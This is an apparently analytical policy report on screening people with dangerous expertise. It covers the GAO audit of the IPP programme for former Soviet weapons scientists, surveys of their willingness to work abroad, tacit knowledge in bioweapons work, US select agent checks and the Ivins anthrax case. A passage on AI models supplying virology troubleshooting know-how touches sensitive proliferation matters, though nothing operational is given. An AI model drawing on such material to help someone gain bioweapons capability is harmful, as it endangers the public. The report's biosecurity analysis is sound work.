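The department disputed the main finding, telling GAO that financial information on all IPP projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and that these participants had received most of the money. The claim about money agrees with GAO's sample, in which people who declared experience received about 60% of the payments, but the claim that most participants had weapons experience does not. GAO had no way to assess that claim, and doubted that the department could have analysed every payment record in the time it took to comment on the draft.

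Both could be right, because the sample was not random. GAO warned that its findings about the sampled projects could not be applied to the whole programme, and the department complained that the auditors had not always followed this warning themselves. The 54% figure should therefore not be applied to all 16,770 people the department said it had engaged. But 58 projects still fell short of the 60% rule, which applied to each project separately.

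The department also questioned the value of asking scientists about weapons. It said that US agencies gave little weight to what institute staff said under direct questioning, and that in 2006 the Energy and State Departments and the Defense Contract Audit Agency had agreed that such questions were counterproductive during a financial audit. GAO answered that its figures came from laboratory data and payment records, not from its interviews. But the payment records contained the participants' own declarations, so some of the department's doubt applies to them too. It applies equally to the department's claim that most participants had weapons experience, which drew on information from the same payment organisations.

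The department conceded more on procedure. In *Written Testimony of Adam M. Scheinman*, Scheinman (2008) spoke to Congress for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran IPP within the department. He listed better verification of scientists' weapons backgrounds among the improvements under way or soon to be accelerated, but rejected a "fundamental reevaluation" of the programme.

### What an undeclared past can mean

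GAO wrote that 54% of participants "did not claim" weapons experience. *Combating Nuclear Proliferation* (2008), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of the January 2008 hearing, shows that members of Congress restated this in different ways. Dingell said that more than half "may not have had" such experience. Representative John Shimkus went further and said that the department had funded scientists with no technical background in weapons of mass destruction. Some participants surely had none, but GAO could not tell from its audit how many.

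Many of the participants who did not declare any weapons experience had probably never done weapons work, but others may have been obeying instructions or avoiding trouble with their own government. The Moscow centre's and CRDF's forms had no code for "none", so a blank might have meant that a person had no weapons experience, would not disclose it or had not finished the form. Someone with only indirect experience counted towards the 60%, but might have found no suitable code on the Moscow centre's list. Some of the 58 failing projects may therefore have met the rule as the department defined it.

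Staff could also have overstated their experience. An institute trying to reach 60% had a reason to encourage its staff to exaggerate their weapons work, and hardly anyone could contradict them. However, so many projects fell short on paper that few institutes can have felt much pressure to encourage exaggeration. The true share of people with weapons experience could have been above or below the 46% who claimed it.

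The dates of birth are firmer evidence because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to discuss weapons. At least 15% of the participants were too young to have had much chance of gaining Soviet-era experience, and the share may have been higher because some dates were missing. These people almost certainly did not meet the programme's own eligibility criterion, but they could have gained dangerous expertise after 1991.

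The payment records also covered only people IPP had paid, so they could not show whom the programme had missed. Dingell told the hearing that, according to senior Energy Department officials who spoke to his staff, the Russians would never let the department near anyone they really cared about. He said IPP's deputy director agreed. Shimkus reported that his party's committee staff had found IPP was funding only three of the 18 Russian institutes on the State Department's high-risk list. The science centres may have been working with some of the other 15, so this does not prove that the US had neglected them. But if the officials were right, IPP would have missed the scientists who mattered most even if every certificate was honest.

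### What changed afterwards

The Energy Department reassessed the programme after the hearing. According to GAO's notes on its recommendations, the department reviewed all IPP payments since 1994, identified at least one institute of possible concern and cancelled two projects there. It also planned to phase out more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010.

By November 2008, officials said that the department's Office of Intelligence was reviewing the list of foreign participants in every project to verify their weapons backgrounds. This came much closer to verification than anything IPP had done before, because intelligence files can contain evidence that neither the scientist nor the institute controls. GAO marked its recommendation on verification as implemented, but its note gives no count of the names the office confirmed or rejected. The public could also no longer follow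 the programme's reach through its budget documents, because the department's budget request for 2010 dropped the number of former weapons scientists engaged as a performance measure. By September 2011, the only measure left was the share of costs that came from outside the US government.

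## Do seniority and weapons experience show who would spread dangerous knowledge?

Seniority and weapons experience are better evidence of a scientist's ability to spread dangerous knowledge than of willingness to do so. In a survey of Russian scientists in the early 2000s, older respondents were less inclined than younger ones to consider a job in a hostile state, and those who had done weapons research were as inclined as those who had not. Even if every certificate that reached the science centres and IPP had been accurate, the certificates would have described only part of the risk.

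### Who said they would consider going

Deborah Ball, a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. Their paper *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports that one-fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. Their conference paper of the same year, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, gives North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq as examples. The State Department was probably citing this survey when it wrote that 20% of Russian scientists with weapons expertise would consider such work. If so, it described the sample too narrowly, because many respondents had not worked on weapons, only in fields that could be relevant to them.

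The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a December 2004 lecture in which Ball broke the answers down by group. Of the respondents, who came from 20 institutes, 21% would consider going. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less likely to consider it, but experience of weapons-related research made no difference.

Ball and Gerber's finding of no difference between people with and without weapons experience is imprecise, because it rests on 602 respondents. Even if the sample had split evenly between the two groups, they could easily have missed a gap of five or six percentage points, though they would hardly have missed it if one group had been twice as willing as the other. The survey also left out the core of the nuclear complex, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes.

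The age finding matters more for a seniority rule, because a rule that favours seniority will usually favour age as well. Few people in their twenties ran Soviet weapons laboratories. The overlap is not complete, since a 60-year-old technician is not senior in the science centres' sense.

A later paper on the same 602 scientists, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, suggests one reason for the pattern. Respondents' views of a scientist's responsibility to society varied mainly with age, and the younger ones leaned towards individualistic norms. The pattern may also have more ordinary causes, since younger scientists have more years of earnings to gain from a move and often have fewer ties at home. A single survey cannot separate the effect of age from that of having grown up in the Soviet Union, so the finding may not hold for older scientists in another country or decade.

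### Did the grants make people less willing?

Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been turned down, and 38% had never applied. Among grant holders, 12% were willing to move to one of the four countries, compared with 25% of the other respondents. Ball told her audience that "the programs work".

These two shares do not fit the overall figure of 21%. If half the sample held grants, shares of 12% and 25% would average 18.5%, and rounding cannot account for the difference. The 12% and 25% might be estimates adjusted for age and other traits, or come from a slightly different question, but the lecture summary does not explain the difference. The discrepancy affects how much the grants seem to have achieved. If 21% and 25% are both right, the share among grant holders must be about 17%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to eight. In a simple random sample,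 chance alone would still be unlikely to produce an eight-point gap, but these respondents were clustered in 20 institutes, which makes the estimate less certain.

Western funders did not assign the grants at random, either. They chose scientists with good projects and often with foreign contacts, who may have been less willing to go because they had better prospects than a job in Tehran. Respondents who held only Russian grants were no less willing than others to go. This is some evidence against that explanation, since Russian funders presumably also picked successful scientists. The fairest comparison would be with the 12% who had applied for Western grants and failed, but there were only about 72 of them, too few for a precise answer, and the lecture summary combines them with those who never applied.

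The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants, and Ball worked at a laboratory that took part in IPP. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a scientist who depends on Western money has an obvious reason to tell a Western-funded researcher that he would never work for Iran. This alone could have produced some of the gap between the groups.

### What scientists did

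Saying in a survey that you would work in North Korea is easier than moving there. Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, surveyed people in places that were closed to Ball and Gerber, including the weapons cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. In the five nuclear cities he studied, more than 62% of employees earned less than $50 a month and 58% of experts had taken second jobs. Yet only 14% wanted to work outside Russia, and 6% were interested in moving "any place at all". At three missile enterprises, 21% said they would work in another country's military complex. This happens to match Ball and Gerber's overall figure, but respondents could have taken "another country" to mean France just as easily as North Korea.

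Far fewer people are known to have acted. In their introduction to Tikhonov's report, Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal describe one known attempt by a large group to leave. In 1992, the authorities in Moscow took a group of missile experts from Miass off a plane about to leave for North Korea. They knew of no concrete evidence that other groups or individuals had left. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, guessed that several hundred of the 4,084 Russian researchers on temporary assignments abroad in 1996 were in countries that worried the West, but he was counting researchers of every kind.

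In *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker thought that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. He thought the trade in expertise might be taking other forms, with foreign governments hiring scientists to work on weapons projects from inside Russia, or scientists sending advice by email or fax. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described another route, in which institutions in the former Soviet Union trained foreign specialists. In July 1998, the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

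Scientists can pass on a great deal of knowledge without emigrating, and a question about moving abroad would miss this. The question might also make senior people look safer than they are, because professors do the teaching and directors receive the foreign delegations.

Some of the reported cases involve senior people. According to Tucker, Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work, but received no reply. In 2011, The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* discussed suspicions that a man named Danilenko, who had spent three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute, had helped Iran's nuclear programme. Danilenko denied this and said that his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. These cases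 show that seniority doesn't guarantee someone will keep dangerous knowledge to themselves, but they can't show that senior people were more likely to sell it, because directors write memoirs and attract journalists, while a technician who did the same thing might leave no public trace.

Retired specialists complicate the age finding further. Ball and Gerber questioned scientists who were still at institutes, but Rumyantsev and Kholodov (2003), in *Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities*, argued that retired specialists might pose a greater risk than current staff. By 2002, people in the nuclear industry earned an average of $233 a month, compared with the Russian average of $146, and secrecy rules kept them from almost all private travel abroad. Once a specialist left a closed city, the authorities could no longer enforce those rules properly. Rumyantsev and Kholodov had a reason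 to stress the danger, because they ran a development centre in Snezhinsk and wanted international support for more such centres. Even if they overstated it, an older scientist may be less willing to sell knowledge than a younger colleague and still have more chances to do so after retirement.

### Skill that cannot be written down

The argument for seniority is about capability, and its strength depends on how much weapons knowledge is held by people rather than in documents. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as a feel for when an experiment is going wrong. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in a protocol, formula or drawing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that tacit knowledge has been a greater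 obstacle to these programmes than access to technology.

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon from these. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the institute came to work beside them, and then needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to local equipment, skills and conditions. Although both facilities were in the Soviet Union and their staff wanted to help each other, the whole effort took five years and the result differed from the original design.

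Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes tacit knowledge as residing in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals build up personal knowledge over years of practice and may be unaware of some of it. They pass it on by working side by side with someone for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge, which exceeds the sum of what the members know and which no single member fully possesses. When a team breaks up, each member leaves with a personal share, and the communal part tends to disappear. Organisations hold further knowledge in their habits and in how they divide up work.

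The science centres' rule counted senior individuals, so it gave a project the same credit for ten senior scientists from ten different programmes as for ten who had worked together for 20 years, although a foreign government would gain far more by hiring the second group. The rule also gave no credit for the technicians and junior staff who made such a group effective. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed some 40,000 people, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers. Tucker noted that technicians had learned sensitive information about virulent strains and the design of devices to spread them.

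If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, redirection programmes that pay a weapons team to stay together also preserve communal knowledge that would have faded if its members had left. Some conservative members of Congress made a similar objection to joint US–Russian research on dangerous pathogens, saying it could help Russia keep its weapons teams intact. Anne Harrington of the State Department replied that Russia would go on studying these pathogens anyway and that the US was better off engaging the key experts. Her reply is reasonable where the team would have survived without American money, but weaker for institutes that were otherwise collapsing.

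The same account implies that a lone retired specialist is less dangerous. Rumyantsev and Kholodov assumed that such a person keeps the sensitive knowledge of a whole career, but on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, the specialist keeps only his own part of that knowledge, and skills can decay.

### Leaders, specialists and technicians

In the early 1990s, many American experts believed that only a handful of Russian specialists could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer reports that common estimates in Washington put the number of scientists of proliferation concern at 500, with 200 in the nuclear field, 200 in rocketry and 100 in chemical and biological weapons. If the danger came from people who could lead a weapons programme, a collaboration programme could concentrate on a few people at the top.

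Schweitzer thought these estimates "grossly off the mark". He argued that most countries of concern already had leaders for their programmes and were looking for specialists to fill in particular technical details. They had an even greater need for engineers and technicians who had helped turn a design or an agent into a usable weapon. He estimated 60,000 people, with 30,000 from the aerospace industry, 20,000 from the nuclear complex and 10,000 from the chemical and biological sectors. He was looking for joint projects at Russian institutes himself, which may have inclined him towards a large number. But these people were valuable for their long hands-on experience of building and testing real weapons, whatever their rank.

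The case for senior people is stronger than Schweitzer allowed, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley provides some of the support for it. Making a biological weapon has many stages that need different skills, and she regards fitting the stages together as one of the main obstacles. Someone who has run a programme knows which groups must talk to each other, what usually fails and what order to do things in. She also writes that most covert programmes start with little or no relevant expertise and are organised in ways that hinder learning. Such a programme would gain a lot from an experienced leader.

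Schweitzer and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about what buyers lack. This may be partly because he was writing about every kind of weapon and she was writing about biological ones, but neither counts the programmes that had leaders but lacked technicians, or the reverse. Seniority is a good proxy for capability if the typical buyer is starting from nothing. If the buyer already has trained scientists and a working organisation, the most useful recruit might be a mechanical engineer whom the science centres' rule would not have counted.

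Both accounts support using hands-on experience rather than rank as the criterion. IPP's rules were better in this respect than the science centres' because they ignored rank, but IPP's declarations did not record the length or quality of anyone's experience.

### The dispute over younger scientists

Tacit knowledge is also relevant to the US laboratories' disagreement about younger participants in IPP. Argonne's representative was inclined to question their inclusion, while Lawrence Livermore's officials would have accepted them.

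Livermore was right that expertise passes from one generation to the next. If people learn weapons skills by working beside those who have them, a physicist who joined a design team after the 1991 cut-off might even have become more capable than a designer who retired that year and whose colleagues had scattered. But a chemist of the physicist's age who worked in the next building, and never with the weapons staff, would have learned nothing dangerous from being nearby. The useful facts are whom a person worked with and on what, which can't be learned from a date of birth.

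Younger staff were also more exposed to the pressures that the programmes were meant to relieve. Tucker reports that some directors of former bioweapons centres dismissed junior scientists and technicians to keep their best people. The institute at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28% of its scientists with PhDs. If many of those who left had useful skills, a programme that worked through institutes and favoured senior people was aimed at the group with the most secure jobs. Ball and Gerber's finding on age supports this concern, since younger scientists were more likely to consider an offer.

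GAO's objection that IPP was helping weapons institutes recruit is still reasonable, because new recruits can learn from the veterans. It applies most to paying new recruits who know nothing about weapons, and much less to helping a 35-year-old who has lost their job after ten years of weapons work. An age limit doesn't distinguish between these two people if they are the same age.

### Does AI weaken the barrier?

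If AI models can supply the practical know-how that used to come only from experienced colleagues, rank and years of service become weaker signs of who is dangerous. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that models have begun to do this. His main evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, in which test-takers are given a description or image of a failed laboratory experiment and must identify what went wrong. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions chosen from their own areas, and teams of experts scored about 40%. The best AI model available in early 2025 scored about 45%.

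Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that such tools remove the barrier. She argues that users without basic training cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions are explicit knowledge, which does not give anyone manual skill or a functioning team. In her view, analysts who expect AI to solve the problem have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down.

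The test results and her argument are largely compatible. Troubleshooting questions with written answers measure the knowledge that experts can put into words when asked. Moulange accepts that the test does not cover physical skills, and it does not cover communal knowledge either. But it showed that much of what scientists had regarded as tacit could be written down, and AI can now do more than a model from early 2025 could.

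People with some training probably gain most from AI. Moulange has heard from PhD students who take a failed experiment to a chatbot instead of waiting for a monthly meeting with their professor. This is anecdotal, and he knows of no regular survey of how much AI helps working scientists. But it fits both sides of the argument, because a PhD student, unlike a complete novice, has enough skill to judge and carry out the advice. If the pattern holds, AI narrows the gap between junior and senior scientists but leaves untrained people some way behind. A criterion based on seniority would then miss more of the capable people than it did in the 1990s, though one based on laboratory experience would still be informative.

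### When capability and willingness pull apart

Suppose, for illustration, that a redirection grant halves the chance that its recipient will accept a foreign offer. It would cut a senior scientist's chance by five percentage points if that chance was 10%, and a younger scientist's by 15 points if it was 30%. If the two have equal opportunities, giving the grant to the senior scientist does more good only if that scientist is more than three times as capable.

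Nobody has measured these quantities. A threefold difference in capability is plausible between a veteran weapons designer and a recent graduate, so the State Department's preference for senior people may often have been right despite the age finding. Such a difference is much less plausible between a head of department and a production engineer with the same years of service. The preference was therefore easier to defend when seniority meant long experience than when it meant a title.

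The age finding is mildly encouraging for access programmes, which want people who are unlikely to misuse what they are given. But it is a weak basis for trust, because Ball and Gerber asked about taking a job abroad during a collapse in scientific pay, and a well-paid researcher who misuses a pathogen would have quite different motives. Seniority also makes a mistaken admission more dangerous. A laboratory that admits an experienced microbiologist may add little to that person's skill, but it gives dangerous materials to someone who already knows how to use them.

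## How do governments clear people to work with dangerous pathogens?

The US government clears people to work with dangerous pathogens mainly by searching official records for reasons to refuse them. The search is wide and reliable, but it finds only conduct that a court, police force or other public body already knows about. For the most dangerous pathogens, laboratories must also judge applicants' character and keep monitoring them after they start work.

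### The federal check

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers the laboratories that hold select agents and approves each person who may handle them. According to the program's *FAQ*, a person has access if they possess an agent or could gain possession of one, so a cleaner who could pick up a vial needs the same approval as the professor who runs the laboratory. Anyone without approval may enter only with an approved escort, or when the agents are locked away or in another room.

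Each laboratory has a "responsible official", who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance and requests approval for its staff. The applicant sends a signed form and fingerprints to the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, an FBI unit in West Virginia. Analysts there search electronic records in what is called a "security risk assessment". The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists their sources, including criminal and court records, warrants, immigration files, terrorism data, mental health records held by the military and the veterans' department, and classified files on open federal investigations. The FBI reports what it finds, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides whether to approve the applicant.

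The law requires them to refuse a "restricted person", meaning anyone who:

- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully;
- is in the US unlawfully;
- has a past commitment to a mental institution, or a formal ruling that they are "a mental defective", in the statute's dated phrase;
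- is a national of a country that the State Department has found to support terrorism repeatedly, unless they are a US permanent resident, or acts for such a country's government;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces; or
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Officials may also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. They may refuse other people if they judge it necessary to protect public, animal or plant health.

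Approval lasts for up to three years, but officials can cancel it at any time. The FBI receives an automatic alert if police arrest an approved person.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report, 8,902 people had approval at the end of that year. Officials granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, and refused 18 people because they were restricted persons.

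| Reason for refusal | People in 2024 | Records that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| In the US unlawfully | 7 | Immigration files |
| Conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 6 | Criminal records matched by fingerprint |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 | Arrest records, or the applicant's own answers |
| Ruling of mental incapacity | 1 | Court, military and veterans' records |
| Under indictment | 1 | Court records |

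Refusals ranged from 10 to 30 a year between 2015 and 2023. By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 checks since the programme began and found 500 restricted persons, or about 0.6%.

### What the records establish

The FBI can use fingerprint matches and immigration files to establish who an applicant is, whether American courts have convicted them and whether they are in the country lawfully. The State Department never had verification this complete for Soviet weapons scientists.

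These facts are fairly weak evidence of what someone will do with a pathogen. Most of the categories also appear in the federal law on who may not own a gun, and Congress did not derive them from studies of people who misuse pathogens. None of the 18 people refused in 2024 fell into the terrorism or nationality categories. Some may have been dangerous, but a scientist whose visa has lapsed is not obviously more likely to steal anthrax than a colleague whose visa is valid. The FBI also tells applicants that marijuana use within the past year disqualifies them, even if they live in a state where it is legal.

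Records can also be missing. The FBI's list of sources includes Canadian police and court files but no other country's criminal records, so a clean result is less informative about a researcher who has just arrived from Europe or Asia than about one who grew up in Ohio. Immigration and terrorism data fill part of this gap. For foreign-born applicants, a second type of alert notifies the FBI if the Department of Homeland Security later receives matching fingerprints.

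A low refusal rate does not show that the check is useless, since people who know they would fail have little reason to apply. Nobody knows how many such people there are. The absence of any reported theft in 2024 is weak evidence that the check works, because thefts would probably be very rare even without it.

People who think they have been wrongly refused can appeal within 180 days, but they must state the factual basis of the appeal. This makes the process more helpful to someone the FBI has mistaken for another person than to someone with a 20-year-old conviction and a clean professional record since. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. In 2009, the National Research Council recommended that the government keep the check but let appeals consider the circumstances of a disqualifying event as well as factual errors.

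### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

In 2012 the US health department, HHS, placed the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties in a category called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. Of the 230 institutions registered at the end of 2024, 119 were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. Institutions with Tier 1 agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor them afterwards.

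The government leaves institutions to judge whether a person is suitable. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends a "whole person" assessment and suggests reviewing information such as past addresses, employment, degrees, professional licences, minor convictions and references. Reviewers might ask referees whether the person is honest, emotionally stable or vulnerable to coercion. They can weigh an old arrest against years of good work, which the FBI's categories do not allow. They can also treat hiding a conviction as evidence of dishonesty, even when the conviction itself would not matter. But most of the suggested checks are optional, including credit checks and drug tests, so two universities could assess the same person quite differently.

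The guidance suggests that institutions collect more information about supervisors than about other staff, including complaints against them, how long their subordinates stay and what departing staff say in exit interviews. Access programmes rarely treat seniority as a reason for closer examination. Doing so is sensible because a head of laboratory can do more damage than a technician and has fewer people supervising them, although a department may find it awkward to investigate its most successful professor.

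The monitoring exists because people can change. The Federal Select Agent Program describes three kinds of insider threat: an impostor who joins a laboratory to steal from it, an employee who is coerced or manipulated, and a legitimate researcher who misuses an agent after a major life event. A check at hiring might catch the impostor, but it cannot detect a later crisis. Institutions must therefore have a way for staff to report their own problems and their colleagues' worrying behaviour. They may also periodically review performance, health and criminal records.

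This combination of background checks and continued observation is usually called a personnel reliability programme. The US military used such programmes for people who handled nuclear weapons long before anyone applied the idea to university biologists.

### Bruce Ivins

The most important case in the debate over these programmes is Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17 others. He had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland since 1980. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes him as a senior microbiologist with a PhD, more than 50 publications on anthrax and a national reputation for producing pure spores. Investigators relied on his expertise in the first months of the case.

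His position gave him access that few others had. In 1997 he created a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029, and by all accounts he was its sole custodian. He kept it in a cold room among hundreds of other flasks, and his two technicians could not describe the flask to investigators. His transfer log contained a 100 ml arithmetic error and omitted some withdrawals, but nobody seems to have noticed before the FBI examined it.

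Ivins could also work alone at night. In the first seven months of 2001, he spent less than nine hours in total in the high-containment suite outside normal hours. In September, he spent more than 31. The suite contained equipment for growing and drying spores, and he was alone there on several nights shortly before each set of letters was mailed. He could not explain these hours to investigators. The laboratory's entry system had recorded them, but a manager who noticed them in September 2001 might have assumed he was just working hard to meet a deadline.

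According to the Justice Department, his long career also gave him a motive. He had devoted more than 20 years to an anthrax vaccine programme that was under attack, and he feared that it would close. The programme revived after the letters. An access programme that treats a long career as evidence of low willingness to cause harm assumes that the person has too much to lose. That assumption may not hold for someone who expects to lose their work anyway.

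### The warning signs

In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, the chief judge of the federal court in Washington authorised a panel to study Ivins's psychiatric records. CBS News' *Panel* reports that its nine members, most of them psychiatrists, found a long history of mental illness that began before the Army hired him. About a year before he started work, he had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist he was seeing. He left his psychiatric history off the institute's annual medical forms, which relied on self-declaration, but he named this psychiatrist on other disclosure forms and signed waivers that would have let investigators read his records. The investigators never interviewed her or asked for the records.

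The panel concluded that this history would have disqualified Ivins from a "secret" clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if the screeners had known of it. The screeners had a lead to evidence that was independent of both Ivins and his employer, but they did not follow it.

More warning signs appeared after the attacks. A few months later, Ivins tested his building for anthrax without permission, found it only in his own work area, cleaned it up and did not report it. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004. That same month, he told the FBI for the first time that he had produced some of the spores in RMR-1029 himself, rather than getting them all from another Army laboratory. In his last months at the institute, colleagues saw his condition deteriorate and noticed a black eye from a drunken fall, but many reported nothing. In November 2007, after the FBI had searched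 his house, the Army withdrew his access to the strain used in the letters. It withdrew his access to all laboratories in March 2008.

The FBI's records check would probably not have stopped Ivins. The unit that runs it opened only in April 2003, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*. Even if the check had existed in 2001, he does not appear to have fitted any of the categories it screens for. He had burgled two sorority houses, but the Justice Department mentions no conviction, and seeing a psychiatrist voluntarily does not count as a commitment. He was committed involuntarily in July 2008, after he threatened in group therapy to kill colleagues and others. Lawfare quotes the panel's view that only this commitment prevented a mass shooting. The commitment would also have made him a restricted person,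 but he had lost access to every laboratory four months earlier, and he died less than three weeks later.

### How strong is the case against him?

Because Ivins killed himself, no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department wrote that investigators had "conclusively" traced the spores in the letters to RMR-1029. In 2011, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports its main finding, that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the specialised knowledge to prepare the spores.

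The committee did not say that he was innocent. The National Academies explain that it did not examine the handwriting, fingerprints or behavioural evidence. The FBI replied that its conclusion had always rested on the investigation as a whole. The behavioural panel, which saw the wider file, found the FBI's case persuasive, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). But the panel's chairman had been a consultant to the FBI on the same investigation, so its review was not fully independent.

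Better screening in 1980 could have saved five lives if Ivins was guilty, but if he was not, it would have deprived the Army of a leading vaccine researcher and left the attacker free. Either way, the screeners missed information that their own rules treated as disqualifying.

### Can anyone predict misuse?

The behavioural panel started with a man it believed to be guilty. It showed that his records contained alarming information, but not how many other scientists have similar records and never harm anyone. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel's members did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of them believed that such a profile exists.

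The investigation also shows how easily investigators can suspect the wrong person. In August 2002, the FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute, became widely known. He had had access to the strain of anthrax used in the attacks, seemed to know how someone might spread it by post and had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic that treats it, which he was taking for a persistent infection. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. Investigators suspected an innocent man even with a known crime, 10,000 interviews and several years to work, so a university committee can hardly expect to recognise a future attacker from a CV and three references.

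In 2009, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against a national personnel reliability programme because it found too little evidence that the measures would reduce the insider threat. It also doubted that any test could identify malevolent intent. It preferred to strengthen ordinary hiring checks and a sense of shared responsibility among laboratory staff. The National Research Council's committee was just as sceptical of screening tools and put more weight on how laboratories supervise people once they work there.

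The Tier 1 rules of 2012 are a compromise between these views and the lesson many people drew from the Ivins case. They made reliability checks compulsory, but only for work with the most dangerous agents, and each institution runs its own checks.

### Deterrence and early warning

A reliability programme can be useful without predicting anything. An impostor may choose an easier target if he expects a laboratory to call his former employers. An employee who knows that colleagues will report odd behaviour will find it harder to prepare a theft. A good programme can also get help to someone in trouble long before they become dangerous. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages institutions to let staff "opt out" of Tier 1 work temporarily, for example during a long illness, and does not require the institutions to report it. This makes it easier for people to step back without harming their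 careers, but the government cannot tell how often they do so or whether it has prevented anything.

Early warning has the better evidence of the two. Ivins's colleagues saw him decline, his therapists heard the threats, and the commitment that followed may have saved lives. But the system is fragile. In his case it worked only at the end, and the warning that mattered came from outside the laboratory. People are slow to report a friend, and Ivins juggled at children's parties and wrote poems for departing colleagues. They may be even slower to report a superior, which is why the government, in its guidance, asks institutions to protect those who do.

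More intrusive checks could weaken this kind of warning. The panel's 14 recommendations included requiring people to consent to the release of their medical records to get a security clearance, according to The Washington Times (2011). Such a rule might have exposed Ivins in 1980. But some scientists will stop seeing psychiatrists if they believe it could end their careers, and Ivins revealed to psychiatrists and therapists how dangerous he might be. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A laboratory could reduce the harm by placing people who disclose an illness on temporary leave and permanently excluding people only for threats or deceit.

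### Limits on research by country

The FBI can check only people who are physically in the United States, so it cannot check most staff of foreign laboratories. The US government instead controls funding for research abroad, largely by country.

A law passed in December 2022 bars the health department from funding research by foreign institutions in a "country of concern" if it involves select agents or pathogens that could cause a pandemic. President Trump widened the restriction in May 2025 with the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. In it, he told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in any other country where oversight does not meet American standards. The term covers certain experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order also suspended federally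 funded work of this kind inside the US until the White House had written a new oversight policy. The White House missed the early September 2025 deadline for that policy. The order has no expiry date, so its limits on foreign research carried over into 2026.

These rules use a laboratory's location as a proxy for how safely it works and what its government might do with the results. They require no judgement about individual scientists, so a researcher could become eligible by moving to an approved country. The clause about inadequate oversight is a closer proxy because it concerns how a country supervises its laboratories, not only its relations with the United States. It is also harder to apply, since someone has to find out how well that supervision works.

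## How well do nationality and institutional affiliation stand in for risk?

Nationality and affiliation can indicate whom a hostile government could most easily pressure, but they are weak evidence about any one person. Most people they exclude would probably have done no harm. Governments keep using them because passports and degree certificates are easy to check, and because some states recruit or coerce their own citizens.

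The select agent rules apply nationality to a few countries and a few thousand people. Four other schemes use nationality or affiliation much more widely:

| Scheme | Criterion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed export rules (US) | Citizenship, combined with the type of technology | The employer decides whether to apply for a licence, and the Commerce Department decides whether to grant it |
| Academic Technology Approval Scheme (UK) | Nationality, combined with the subject and level of research | The Foreign Office |
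| Proclamation 10043 (US) | Ties to certain Chinese institutions | The State Department, when it issues or revokes visas |
| AUKUS authorised users | An organisation's place on an approved list | The organisation's own government, then the State Department |

### Deemed exports

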